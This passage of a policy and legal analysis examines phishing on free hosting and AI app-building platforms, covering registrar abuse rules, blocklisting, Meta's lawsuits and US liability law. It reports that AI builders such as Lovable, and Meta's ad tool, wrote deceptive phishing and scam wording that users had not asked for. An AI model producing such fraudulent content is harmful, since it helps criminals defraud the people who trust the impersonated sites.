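Heroku, an app-hosting service owned by Salesforce, responded to abuse by ending its free plans altogether, after letting programmers run small apps on them for more than a decade. Its general manager, Bob Wise, announced the change in August 2022, to take effect that November, and wrote that staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort to manage fraud and abuse" of the plans. Wise didn't say how much of the abuse was phishing. Free computing power also attracts people who want to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense, and a rule against phishing wouldn't stop them.

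When Heroku ended its free plans, students, hobbyists and volunteers running small community tools had to pay, move or shut down. The cheapest replacement cost $5 a month, plus another $5 for a database. That is little for a business, but an obstacle for a teenager without a bank card or a teacher whose 30 pupils each need an app. Heroku also deleted the free databases, so anyone who missed the warning emails lost their data.

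It is hard to tell what the public gained from the change. None of Interisle's studies from before or after it list Heroku among the leading providers, so their figures can't show whether phishing on Heroku fell or where it went.

Glitch, which let people build and remix small web apps in a browser, stopped hosting apps in July 2025. FreePhish had found that Glitch removed only 21.3% of reported phishing pages, with a median delay of almost 35 hours. But abuse on Glitch wasn't growing, as Interisle counted 4,903 attacks in its 2024 study and 4,707 in its 2025 study. Paying customers lost their hosting too, so the closure offers little evidence about free plans in particular. Users could still download their code and redirect visitors to a new address, but somebody had to do that for each project, and many were old classroom exercises or demonstrations that their makers no longer maintained.

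Both closures removed honest projects to save the company money and trouble. An app-building platform could do the same at any time, and a legal duty that made free hosting expensive enough would encourage it. But new customers of Lovable or Replit find out that the product works by publishing for free, so these platforms have more to lose from ending free hosting than an established host.

### Warning pages

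Ngrok took the milder step of warning visitors. Its service gives a public web address to a program running on someone's own computer, which is useful both for showing a client unfinished work and for phishing. Visitors to a free user's page first see a notice that the site is served through ngrok and a warning about giving away personal information, and they have to click a button to continue. Paying customers can turn the notice off.

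Honest users keep the free service, but the warning page makes them look less professional. It can also break programs that request data from other programs through a browser, because they may receive the warning page instead of the data. Developers have to add a special instruction to their code to avoid this.

The notice protects only visitors who read it, and many might not. According to Interisle's 2024 study, Google sends more than 3 million Safe Browsing warnings a day. Interisle suspects that many people misunderstand or ignore them. Those warnings appear only on sites that Google believes are dangerous. A notice on every free page would appear mostly on harmless ones, and people would soon learn to click past it. The victims of the fake Microsoft login in the Lovable case had already solved an arithmetic puzzle to reach it, so one more button probably wouldn't have stopped many of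 them.

A notice could still be worthwhile on pages that ask for a password or card number. Few student projects need either, so it would burden honest users much less. It wouldn't help with pages that only forward visitors, unless the platform also warned people when they were leaving its domain.

### One bad subdomain

One customer's page can get every site on a shared domain blocked. When a browser checks an address such as shop.example.com/login against the Safe Browsing blocklist, it looks up both the exact page and shorter versions of the address, including example.com on its own. If the list has an entry for example.com, the browser blocks every subdomain under it.

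In October 2025, Safe Browsing flagged some test sites run by the developers of Immich, a free program for storing photos. The sites were harmless copies of Immich, but browsers then showed a red warning on everything under immich.cloud. The developers concluded that a single flagged subdomain could trigger warnings across the whole domain, and they moved the test sites to a separate one.

Co.cc was a Korean service that gave away subdomains. In 2011 Google deliberately removed more than 11 million co.cc sites from its search results, including legitimate ones, because so many of the sites were spam.

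The Public Suffix List, a public file that Mozilla started and volunteers maintain, reduces this risk. It lists domains under which unrelated people can have their own names, including .com and .co.uk but also github.io and vercel.app. Browsers use it mainly to stop one site from setting cookies for other sites under the same domain. A security tool can use it to treat two vercel.app subdomains as separately owned, like two .com domains, and judge each on its own record. However, tools don't have to use the list, and a company can still set its mail filter to block all of vercel.app.

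Hosts can also put their customers' pages on a separate domain from their own. GitHub did this in 2013, when it moved users' sites from github.com to github.io. If a blocklist included github.io, programmers could still reach their code on github.com.

A separate domain and an entry on the list are easy precautions for an app-building platform, and honest customers have every reason to want them. But when bad pages are blocked one at a time, a host is less likely to lose its whole domain and so has much less reason to remove phishing quickly. The pages still benefit from the shared name because, as Strutt and Piscitello note, companies implicitly trust addresses under domains such as pages.dev, whoever made the page. If blocklists no longer put pressure on hosts to keep phishers out, that pressure has to come from somewhere else.

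## What did the disputes over domain registrars establish?

Domain registrars, the companies that register names for customers, can lose the right to sell names if they ignore abuse, a threat free web hosts have never faced. To sell names under .com, .shop or any other generic ending, a registrar must be accredited by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, and sign its standard contract. ICANN also has contracts with registries, which keep the master list of names under each ending. Country-code endings such as .uk and .io mostly follow their own rules.

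### The abuse clause

Under the contract that ICANN introduced in 2013, a registrar had to publish a contact for abuse reports, investigate them promptly and respond "appropriately". Someone at the registrar had to review reports of illegal activity from the police or similar authorities within 24 hours. The contract did not define an appropriate response, so a registrar could forward a phishing report to the customer who had set up the site, and ICANN would have struggled to call that a breach.

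Amendments in force since 5 April 2024 set a firmer rule. As quoted by DNSRF, a research organisation, they require a registrar with "actionable evidence" of domain name system (DNS) abuse to promptly take the steps reasonably necessary to "stop, or otherwise disrupt" it. Registrars helped to negotiate the change, and the chair of their group within ICANN described the aim as "a baseline obligation" in CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023).

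ICANN defines DNS abuse as phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. The definition does not cover fraud in general, so it excludes a shop that takes money for shoes it never sends, unless the shop also phishes for card details.

Evidence is actionable when the information readily available to the registrar is enough to reasonably decide whether the domain is being used for abuse. It can come from an outsider's report or from the registrar's own checks, according to GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a draft from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains. But ICANN only encourages registrars to monitor their domains, so a registrar that doesn't monitor them has no evidence to act on until someone reports abuse.

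"Promptly" has no fixed deadline either. It means within a reasonable time under the circumstances, because ICANN thinks any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others. This leaves the timing largely to the registrar's judgement, even though a fake bank page can do most of its damage within hours.

### Two and a half years of enforcement

In the first two months of the new rules, ICANN's enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains and disable 328 phishing websites, according to ICANN (2024). ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports that it had opened 463 investigations and issued four formal breach notices under the rules by December 2025. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to ICANN figures cited in NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse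 Enforcement* (2026). NiceNIC is itself a registrar, and its abuse record is discussed below.

In August 2026, ICANN terminated a registrar for DNS abuse for the first time. The registrar, an Estonian company called Trustname, had marketed itself as "bulletproof" and let customers who seriously broke its rules move their domains elsewhere. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that Trustname domains impersonated banks and a government tax agency, and that the company did nothing for weeks. Trustname received four breach notices in 78 days before ICANN ended its accreditation.

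Terminating a registrar's accreditation punishes the registrar more than its customers, because ICANN moves the existing domains to another registrar and their owners keep them at no extra cost. The phishers who used Trustname lost a friendly registrar, but someone still had to deal with their domains one by one.

Few complaints to ICANN get as far as a registrar. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed an average of 1,168 abuse complaints a month and rejected 97% of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). One month with about 6,000 invalid complaints raised the average, but the share rejected is still about 95% without it. ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contract and whether the registrar complied, not whether the reported phishing was real, so some of the rejected complaints may have described real crimes.

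Most phishing domains are taken down without ICANN's involvement. In 2025 Netcraft reported 261,995 confirmed phishing domains to registrars and registries, and only 0.34% were outstanding the following April. Netcraft's Luke Wood gave these figures in *SME, weighing in (fork)* (Levy, Wood and colleagues, 2026), an email thread among people working on ICANN policy. He didn't say how long removal took.

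### One domain at a time

The contract still deals with each domain separately, so a registrar that suspends one phishing domain does not have to check whether the same customer has fifty more.

Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) shows how much this can miss. Someone registered 442 .pink domains, each beginning with "teleg", to phish Telegram users. Blocklists caught 77 of them. Several months later, only 34 of the 442 had been suspended, even though the rest followed the same pattern at the same registrar. Interisle also found nearly 32,000 .loan domains that closely matched blocklisted ones but were on no blocklist themselves, and none of them had been suspended.

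The GNSO draft would require a registrar with actionable evidence about one domain to check for others linked to it, for example by a shared account, naming pattern or name servers. The check would not apply to hacked sites with honest owners. The draft also warns against treating all customers of the same reseller or privacy service as a single criminal. It does not yet bind registrars. ICANN opened it for comment in August 2026, and CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* (2026) reports that the drafting group planned to start reviewing the responses at a meeting in Bali.

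The check would also be limited to the registrar's own customers. Most of the .loan and .pink domains appear to belong to FUNNULL, which supplies infrastructure to scam operations in Southeast Asia. FUNNULL registered the .pink names from 00044 to 00099 through three registrars in a single day. The US government sanctioned it in May 2025, but it kept buying domains, some from American registrars.

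Work on bulk registration is further behind. In December 2025 the GNSO voted for a second policy process, on the software interfaces that let customers register large numbers of domains automatically, but it has to wait while the first one makes progress. Interisle estimates that criminals bought 88% of the blocklisted domains in bulk, which it defines as at least ten domains through one registrar with no more than ten minutes between registrations. The largest batch had 10,848 domains and took a little over five hours. Interisle applied this definition only to blocklisted domains, so its figures don't show how many honest customers a limit on bulk registration would inconvenience.

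A rule on linked abuse would suit app-building platforms better than registrars. A small group of accounts posted the thousands of game-cheat pages on Hugging Face mentioned earlier, so checking each offender's other pages would have found most of them. Lovable can also see which projects are copies of a malicious template and compare the requests that produced them. A registrar can look for links only in names, contact details, payment records and technical settings.

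### Meta's lawsuits

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sued three registrars in the United States under trademark law and the law against cybersquatting. Cybersquatting means registering a domain name that copies someone's trademark to profit from it.

Meta brought the first case in October 2019, against OnlineNIC, over about 20 domains such as www-facebook-login.com. OnlineNIC ran a privacy service that appeared in public records as the holder of customers' domains. Meta argued that this made OnlineNIC responsible for the domains as their owner, not just as the company that sold them. The court never decided the point at trial. It found that OnlineNIC had destroyed evidence, and in 2022 a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment of just over $3 million in damages.

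In March 2020, Meta made a similar argument against Namecheap over 45 domains. It complained that Namecheap's privacy service, Whoisguard, had refused to identify the customers behind them. Namecheap said it was protecting customers' privacy and that Meta should use the proper legal channels. The judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2020. The companies settled in April 2022, and Meta received dozens of domains.

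The Freenom case had the biggest practical effect. Freenom gave away domains under five country-code endings, including .tk (Tokelau) and .ml (Mali). In a suit that became public in March 2023, Meta accused Freenom of ignoring abuse complaints while earning advertising money from traffic to abusive domains. Freenom had stopped taking new registrations by then. It settled in February 2024 on confidential terms and announced that it was leaving the domain business.

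None of the three cases produced a ruling after trial that a registrar must prevent phishing. They also depended on domain names that copied Meta's trademarks, which a phishing page doesn't need. The Lovable page that led to a fake Microsoft login could have worked just as well at an address made of random words. The suits show that a rich company with a famous trademark can make a registrar change its behaviour or close, but a small credit union whose customers lose their savings to a fake login page probably can't.

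### What happened after Freenom stopped

Freenom is also the closest thing to an experiment on cutting off a free supply. Its domains cost nothing, like Lovable's free subdomains, and in earlier years they accounted for 14% of all phishing attacks, according to Interisle. New registrations then stopped within a few weeks.

The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2023 that Freenom's share of phishing on country-code domains had fallen from over 60% the previous November to under 15%.

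Total phishing rose by nearly 50,000 attacks in the year to April 2024, to just under 1.9 million, as Interisle announced in CircleID (2024). The newer generic endings, many of them very cheap, rose from 25% to 42% of phishing domains. With about 1.1 million phishing domains, that is an increase of roughly 190,000 domains. Phishing on free subdomains also rose, as the yearly counts in the previous section show.

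Phishers seem to have replaced Freenom within about a year, though some of the growth in phishing elsewhere would have happened anyway. The Gazprom campaign on Blogspot described earlier could account for up to 29% of the rise on free subdomains. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened if Freenom had stayed open, and phishing might have grown faster.

Some generic domains sell for as little as $0.49, so phishers who switched to them hardly paid more than before. When Gabon took its .ga ending back from Freenom in 2023, millions of free domains disappeared, and some of them must have been honest users' hobby sites and school projects.

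The Freenom case suggests that a duty on Lovable alone would reduce phishing mostly on Lovable. To reduce phishing overall, a rule would also have to cover the other services where criminals can get a free or nearly free web address.

### Do registrars profit from abuse?

Critics of the registrars now rely heavily on Interisle's June 2026 study. In that study, 8,496,811 of the 84,961,989 generic domains registered in 2025, or 10%, were on a blocklist by 18 May 2026. Interisle thinks the real share of malicious registrations may be closer to 20%. It adds 2% of registrations for domains that blocklists will catch later, then assumes that the lists miss two malicious domains for every three they include. That ratio comes from ICANN researchers who studied batches of domains from early 2025, so the 20% estimate depends on the ratio holding across the whole market.

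CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse*, an industry critique, also disputes the count, objecting that Interisle treats every blocklisted domain as a problem, even when the blocklist provider gives no specific type of abuse. Greg Aaron, a partner at Interisle, replies in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* (Aaron, 2026) that domains labelled "spam" often lead to phishing or malware. He also argues that ICANN's definition of DNS abuse is too narrow because it leaves out the investment scams that FUNNULL supported.

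One customer in Interisle's case studies registered at least 350,000 .bond domains, apparently for an advertising network that unrelated criminals then misused to spread malware. If most of those domains are among the 8.5 million, they make up about 4% of that total and may be wrongly described as "registered by criminals". Meta and two blocklist providers, Spamhaus and SURBL, helped sponsor the study. Interisle says the sponsors did not influence its findings.

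Aaron argues that registrars have a reason to tolerate abuse, because criminals pay for their domains and get no refund after a suspension. But criminals almost never renew, and Interisle concedes that this may make them the least profitable customers. Because some registrars keep selling to them anyway, Interisle infers that those registrars benefit. Another possible explanation is that checking customers would cost more than tolerating the bad ones. In either case, victims bear most of the harm from the abuse.

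The differences between registrars are better evidence that their choices matter. Blocklists included 87.6% of the domains registered through NiceNIC in 2025, compared with 4.7% at GoDaddy, the largest registrar, and 3.0% across the companies in the Tucows group. Criminals look for cheap and tolerant sellers, so a stricter policy at NiceNIC might mostly send them elsewhere. But the registry for .xyz added 7.2 million domains in the year and only 3.8% were blocklisted, so rapid growth doesn't have to attract criminals at NiceNIC's rate. Price and customer checks probably explain some of the differences.

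The profit argument is weaker against an AI builder's free tier. A registrar earns a small fee from each phishing domain, whereas Lovable earns nothing from a free phishing page and pays for the AI that writes it. A young company does have a reason to avoid checks at sign-up, since free users make its growth look better and it may worry that checks would put off people who would later pay. But it has little reason to keep a phishing page online once someone has reported it.

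### Switching off the whole domain

Registrars answer critics by pointing out how little they can see or do. A registrar doesn't store the website, so it can't inspect the code or delete a single page. It can suspend the domain, but that cuts off the whole site, all its subdomains and usually the owner's email.

This is a serious problem when many people share a domain. In CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*, Mohamed Hamed, who runs the phishing-detection company PhishEye, counted 29,300 phishing addresses first seen between July and October 2026. Of these, 31.3% were on hosting platforms such as Cloudflare Pages and Vercel. Interisle reports a much lower share for free subdomains, but it counts attacks rather than addresses. If a bank reports a phishing page on pages.dev to the registrar, the registrar can do nothing useful, because suspending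 pages.dev would take down every legitimate project on it. Interisle, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Why Phishers Love New TLDs Like .shop, .top and .xyz* (2024), warns that such a step would affect "the provider's whole customer base".

Registrars also receive many bad reports. Reg Levy of Tucows told the policy group that one of its registrars had received 98,212 complaints through its phishing forms in 2025, of which only 8,291 were about phishing. The rest included sales enquiries, requests for technical support and arguments about who owned a domain. Namecheap and its sister company Spaceship confirmed phishing in a higher share, 27% of 432,796 reports (Levy, 2026, *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*). Netcraft's high success rate suggests that registrars can act on most reports from a specialist who has already checked them, but the same is not true of complaints sent through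 an open web form.

The loss of itch.io, a site where independent developers publish video games, shows what can happen when a registrar acts on a poor report. In December 2024 BrandShield, a company that looks for misuse of its clients' brands, objected to one page on the site about a game based on Funko's toys. It sent reports of fraud and phishing to itch.io's hosting company and to its registrar, iwantmyname.

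Leaf Corcoran, who founded itch.io, said he removed the page and told both the hosting company and the registrar. The hosting company closed the case. The registrar never answered, and several days later the entire site went offline for some hours. Corcoran suspected that an automatic system had taken it down because nobody at the registrar had closed the complaint. Funko said it had never asked for the whole site to come down.

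ICANN's abuse clause didn't require any of this, because it doesn't cover country-code domains like .io. A registrar with a duty to act promptly on reports could still make the same mistake. Under the 2024 amendments, registrars are supposed to consider collateral damage, but that only helps if they read the customer's reply.

In this dispute, itch.io was in the position Lovable would be in. It hosted other people's pages and could delete the disputed one without touching the rest. Lovable can also remove a single app at a lovable.app address, after reading its code and the requests behind it, so it can't use the registrars' main defence. Lovable will still have to judge some difficult cases and sort through bad reports, as Tucows does. But wrongly removing an app would harm one customer, whereas a registrar's mistake about lovable.app would affect every customer with an app there.

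ICANN's rules don't require Lovable to remove an abusive app. They bind companies as registrars and registries, not as hosts, and a subdomain that a platform gives a customer is not a separately registered domain. *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), lists "unregulated subdomain abuse" as a gap. Even if ICANN adopted a policy on subdomains, it could enforce that policy only through companies that have signed its contracts. A direct duty on Lovable to remove abusive apps would have to come from legislation, the courts or Lovable's own promise.

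## Is the platform liable under United States law?

Someone who typed a card number into the fake UPS page could sue Lovable in an American court. The first obstacle would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most civil claims over content provided by others. The protection usually holds even if the service knew about the content. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court applied it to America Online even though the company had received complaints about the posts, and other courts followed. So an ordinary web host can generally ignore a phishing report without becoming liable to the victims.

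An app-building platform is in a weaker legal position because its own system writes the page. The closest cases, which concern Meta's tools for making advertisements, do not settle the question.

### The three parts of the defence

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) that a company relying on Section 230 must show three things. The company must provide an "interactive computer service", the content must come from "another information content provider", and the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of that content.

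Lovable would easily meet the first condition, which covers almost any service that gives many users access to a server. Lovable is a Swedish company, but the court in *Forrest* held that the defence applies in American courts even when the conduct occurred abroad.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the claim. A victim who argues that Lovable should have refused or removed the page is treating it as a publisher, because publishers decide what to publish. A claim that the platform broke a promise is different. In Calise v. Meta, a suit by Facebook users over scam advertisements, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) rejected the negligence claim but revived the contract claims, according to Courthouse News.

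Lovable's promise to act within 24 hours on confirmed violations is more definite than most of what Meta has told its users. But the people who lost money to the UPS page had no contract with Lovable, so they probably couldn't enforce the promise. Decisions like Calise give platforms a reason to promise less.

The second condition is the difficult one. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. A page can therefore have two providers, and a platform that is one of them loses its protection for that page.

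### Material contribution

Almost every service changes what its users post, if only by resizing a photo, so courts need a way to distinguish handling content from creating it. The Ninth Circuit set out its test in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a case about a roommate-matching website. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, explains that the site lost its protection for a questionnaire that made users answer discriminatory questions, but kept it for an "Additional Comments" box where users could write whatever they liked.

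Under this test, a company becomes a co-creator if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. On the UPS page, that means the false claim to be UPS, the card form and the code that sent the details to Telegram, but not the choice of font.

Roommates.com published what users typed into its open-ended comments box. Lovable's request box is just as open-ended, but Lovable publishes what its own system writes in response.

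### Meta's advertising tools

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining businessman, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his name and face to promote fake investments. He alleged that one Meta tool combined the images, text and audio that scammers supplied in different ways, and that another used generative AI to make the advertisements more engaging. Meta replied that these were neutral tools. In June 2024 the court held that whether the tools were neutral was a factual dispute, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

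Bouck v. Meta went further in March 2026. The plaintiffs had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which generates text and images. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg's opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), drew on a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced several and added its own line about "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

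On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose identities scammers had used. They argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped write them, so Section 230 barred most of their claims.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June under a federal law that blocks certain state-law suits over securities. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta made false statements, and that argument turned their case into a securities suit. Two similar cases ended the same way in July. A phishing victim whose card number was stolen wouldn't face this problem, because the claim wouldn't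 involve securities. But *Forrest* and the March ruling in *Bouck* assessed only what the plaintiffs alleged, and neither court found that Meta had in fact written the fraudulent part of an advertisement.

### Who wrote the phishing page?

Lovable's best argument would be that the unlawful purpose came from the criminal. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, point out that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is unlawful. The criminal chose to impersonate UPS and send the card numbers to Telegram, while Lovable's system wrote a parcel page much as it would have for a real courier.

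The victim would answer that the criminal only typed a request, and Lovable's system wrote the page, the form and the code that passed on the card details. In Proofpoint's tests, Lovable added deceptive wording that the researchers hadn't asked for, and the Reuters journalist found something very similar.

The victim's argument fits the statute better, because "in whole or in part" allows for two creators. It doesn't work equally well for every page, though:

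| How the page came about | The platform's part in the unlawful content | Likely result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uploads a finished phishing page to an ordinary host | None | Protected |
| A criminal pastes finished phishing code into an AI builder | Little, unless the AI rewrites the deceptive parts | Probably protected |
| An AI builder makes a puzzle page that leads to a fake login elsewhere | The puzzle and the link, but not the fake login | Unclear |
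| An AI builder writes a fake UPS page from a short request | Much of the deceptive text and the working code | A question of fact, if courts follow Bouck |

Vercel might be open to a lawsuit over a phishing page made with v0 but safe from one over an identical page that a customer uploaded, even though both pages could do the same damage.

AI companies have sometimes avoided testing whether Section 230 protects their systems' output. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI won the resulting defamation case without relying on Section 230 (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Tran suggests that AI companies don't want to risk a ruling that the output isn't protected.

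A defence that depends on disputed facts is also expensive. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that services without Meta's money will have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win. Cope expects them to remove users' lawful speech to avoid the risk. A small app-building platform, for example, could refuse anything that looks like a login page.

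### Negligence and defective design

Losing the protection of Section 230 only allows a case to continue. The victim still has to show that Lovable broke some legal duty.

Negligence is the obvious claim against a platform. California law presumes that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, but a company generally has no duty to control what a third party does. The judges in *Forrest* and *Bouck* both let negligence claims go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had taken an active part in the fraud. The same allegation against an app-building platform could help a phishing victim both overcome a Section 230 defense and establish a duty of care.

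However, phishing victims usually lose only money, and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. Seeborg thought this rule didn't apply in Bouck because Meta's contract with its users didn't cover the conduct at issue. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts this reasoning because the California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to people who had no contract with the company they sued. If that doubt is justified, a negligence claim against Lovable could fail in California even if Lovable's system wrote every word of the page.

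Lovable could also argue that the criminal, not Lovable, caused the loss. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in November 2026, in suits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The plaintiffs said that social media companies had designed addictive products that radicalised the gunman. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, reports that the court found the gunman's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" for several companies, including Meta and Google. The judges were badly split, and they limited the ruling to the case's unusual facts.

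Phishing is so common on website builders that it would be hard to call extraordinary. Lovable would need to show that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the particular page.

Plaintiffs could also argue that the builder is a defective product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the family of a teenager who killed himself argued that a chatbot was badly designed, and the judge let the case proceed. Tran expects product claims like this to become the main route for lawsuits over AI. A phishing victim could argue that a builder is defective if it will make a bank's login page for anyone who asks. But product liability mostly compensates people for injury and damaged property, so victims who lost only money would face the same problem as in a negligence claim.

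### Aiding and abetting

A victim could instead accuse Lovable of helping the criminal. The leading Supreme Court case is Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which a victim's family sued social media companies for hosting and recommending material from the terrorist group ISIS. The Court held that a company is liable for helping with a wrongful act only if it consciously and culpably took part in the act to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, so they weren't liable.

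Taamneh concerned a federal terrorism law. Under the California rule that Seeborg applied in Bouck, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help. Knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough. But Seeborg thought a jury could find that Meta had specific knowledge, because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed its review. Meta objected that software had done most of the reviewing. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software, and added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer typed the request.

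This reasoning would put an app builder at legal risk because it receives a written request for every page it makes. A project called "ups-flow-harvester" is at least as suspicious as an advertisement for impossible returns.

*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a law blog post, objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review at all. A platform could respond by scanning less. An AI builder couldn't avoid liability as easily, because its model has to process the request to write the page. Even so, if a court treated everything that passes through a company's software as something the company knows, builders would be liable for almost any scam that a user carelessly revealed in the request.

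A specific report from outside is a fairer basis for liability. Once Proofpoint reported the UPS template, Lovable knew which project was harmful and which account owned it. Lovable removed the project. If it had left the project online for another month, a victim from that month would have had a much stronger case.

A platform probably won't lose its Section 230 protection by scanning for abuse. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling that a website keeps this protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content.

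### What UPS could claim

UPS would have an easier case than its customers because Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law, and the Ninth Circuit reads that exception to include federal trademark rights. The exception doesn't cover every claim about identity. The advisers in *Suddeth* argued that it covered the fake endorsements, and Seeborg disagreed.

The best precedent for suing a host over trademarks is Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions (2011). Akanoc rented out servers, and some of the websites on them sold fake Louis Vuitton goods and stayed up after Louis Vuitton sent notices. The Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that Akanoc was liable for contributory trademark infringement, and the final award, including copyright damages, was $10.8 million. Louis Vuitton had to prove that Akanoc knew or had reason to know about the infringement and kept supplying servers it could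 have switched off, but not that Akanoc intended to help the counterfeiters.

The same reasoning would apply to Lovable, which controls every page at a lovable.app address. Under this rule, a company with a well-known trademark has something close to a right to have phishing pages removed once it has reported them. The person whose card was stolen has no such right, and the rule doesn't cover phishing pages that don't use anyone's trademark.

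### Copyright after Cox v. Sony

Phishing pages often copy a company's photographs and text as well as its name, so copyright law gave hosts another reason to remove them. The Supreme Court weakened that reason in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (25 March 2026).

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections people were using to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

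The Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability, or liability for helping someone else infringe. It held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve a customer after learning about the infringement isn't enough to prove intent.

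Because an AI app builder has plenty of lawful uses, a copyright owner could win this kind of claim only if the builder encouraged copying, for example by advertising itself as a tool for cloning other companies' websites. The copyright part of the Akanoc verdict would probably be much harder to win today. *Cox* does not settle whether a builder infringes copyright directly when its own model reproduces a protected page, because Cox hadn't copied anything itself.

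Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have left room for ordinary aiding-and-abetting claims. Under her approach, Cox was not liable because it knew only which connection someone had used, and couldn't tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Lovable knows which account made a page, so it might be liable under Sotomayor's approach if it ignored a specific report.

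The majority opinion in *Cox* is limited to copyright and bases its rule on earlier copyright cases. It doesn't overturn the trademark rule that the Ninth Circuit applied to Akanoc. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, credits Sotomayor with saying that the ruling covers only copyright claims and sets no general rule for intermediaries, but her opinion doesn't say that.

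*Cox* also affects the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which offers online services protection from copyright claims (a "safe harbour") if they meet certain conditions. Hosts must remove material after a valid notice and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Sotomayor objected that internet providers no longer need this protection, since they now face almost no risk of liability for their customers' infringement. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule the Court adopted.

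Hosts still have some reason to comply with the DMCA. They can be liable for a customer's infringement, even if they didn't intend it, if they profit directly from it and have the power to stop it. Lovable can take down a phishing page, but it earns nothing from a free one. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could watch whether services stop following the DMCA, and could make some of the law's conditions compulsory.

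### Laws against particular kinds of abuse

No federal law imposes a general duty on web hosts to prevent phishing. The more specific duties mostly concern sexual images.

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, it has required covered platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule.

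It is unclear whether an app builder is a covered platform. The Act applies mainly to services that primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content". It counts games as user-generated content, so it might count apps too. But visitors to a Lovable app rarely browse Lovable itself, and a collection of unrelated websites is not obviously a "forum". An image-sharing site that a customer builds on Lovable would more easily qualify as a covered platform itself.

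Even if the Act covers Lovable, it applies to images, not to the tools that make them. If an app turned a photograph into a nude image and sent it only to the customer, the person in the photograph would have no published image to report, and the app could keep operating.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service to operate. If a company receives evidence about such a service and still provides services to it 30 days later, the law presumes that the company is knowingly helping. That would fit a builder that hosts a "nudify" app and ignores complaints about it, though 30 days is a long time for the victims. A company that only hosts the app could also argue that Section 230 overrides the state law. That argument would be harder to make for a builder whose AI wrote the app.

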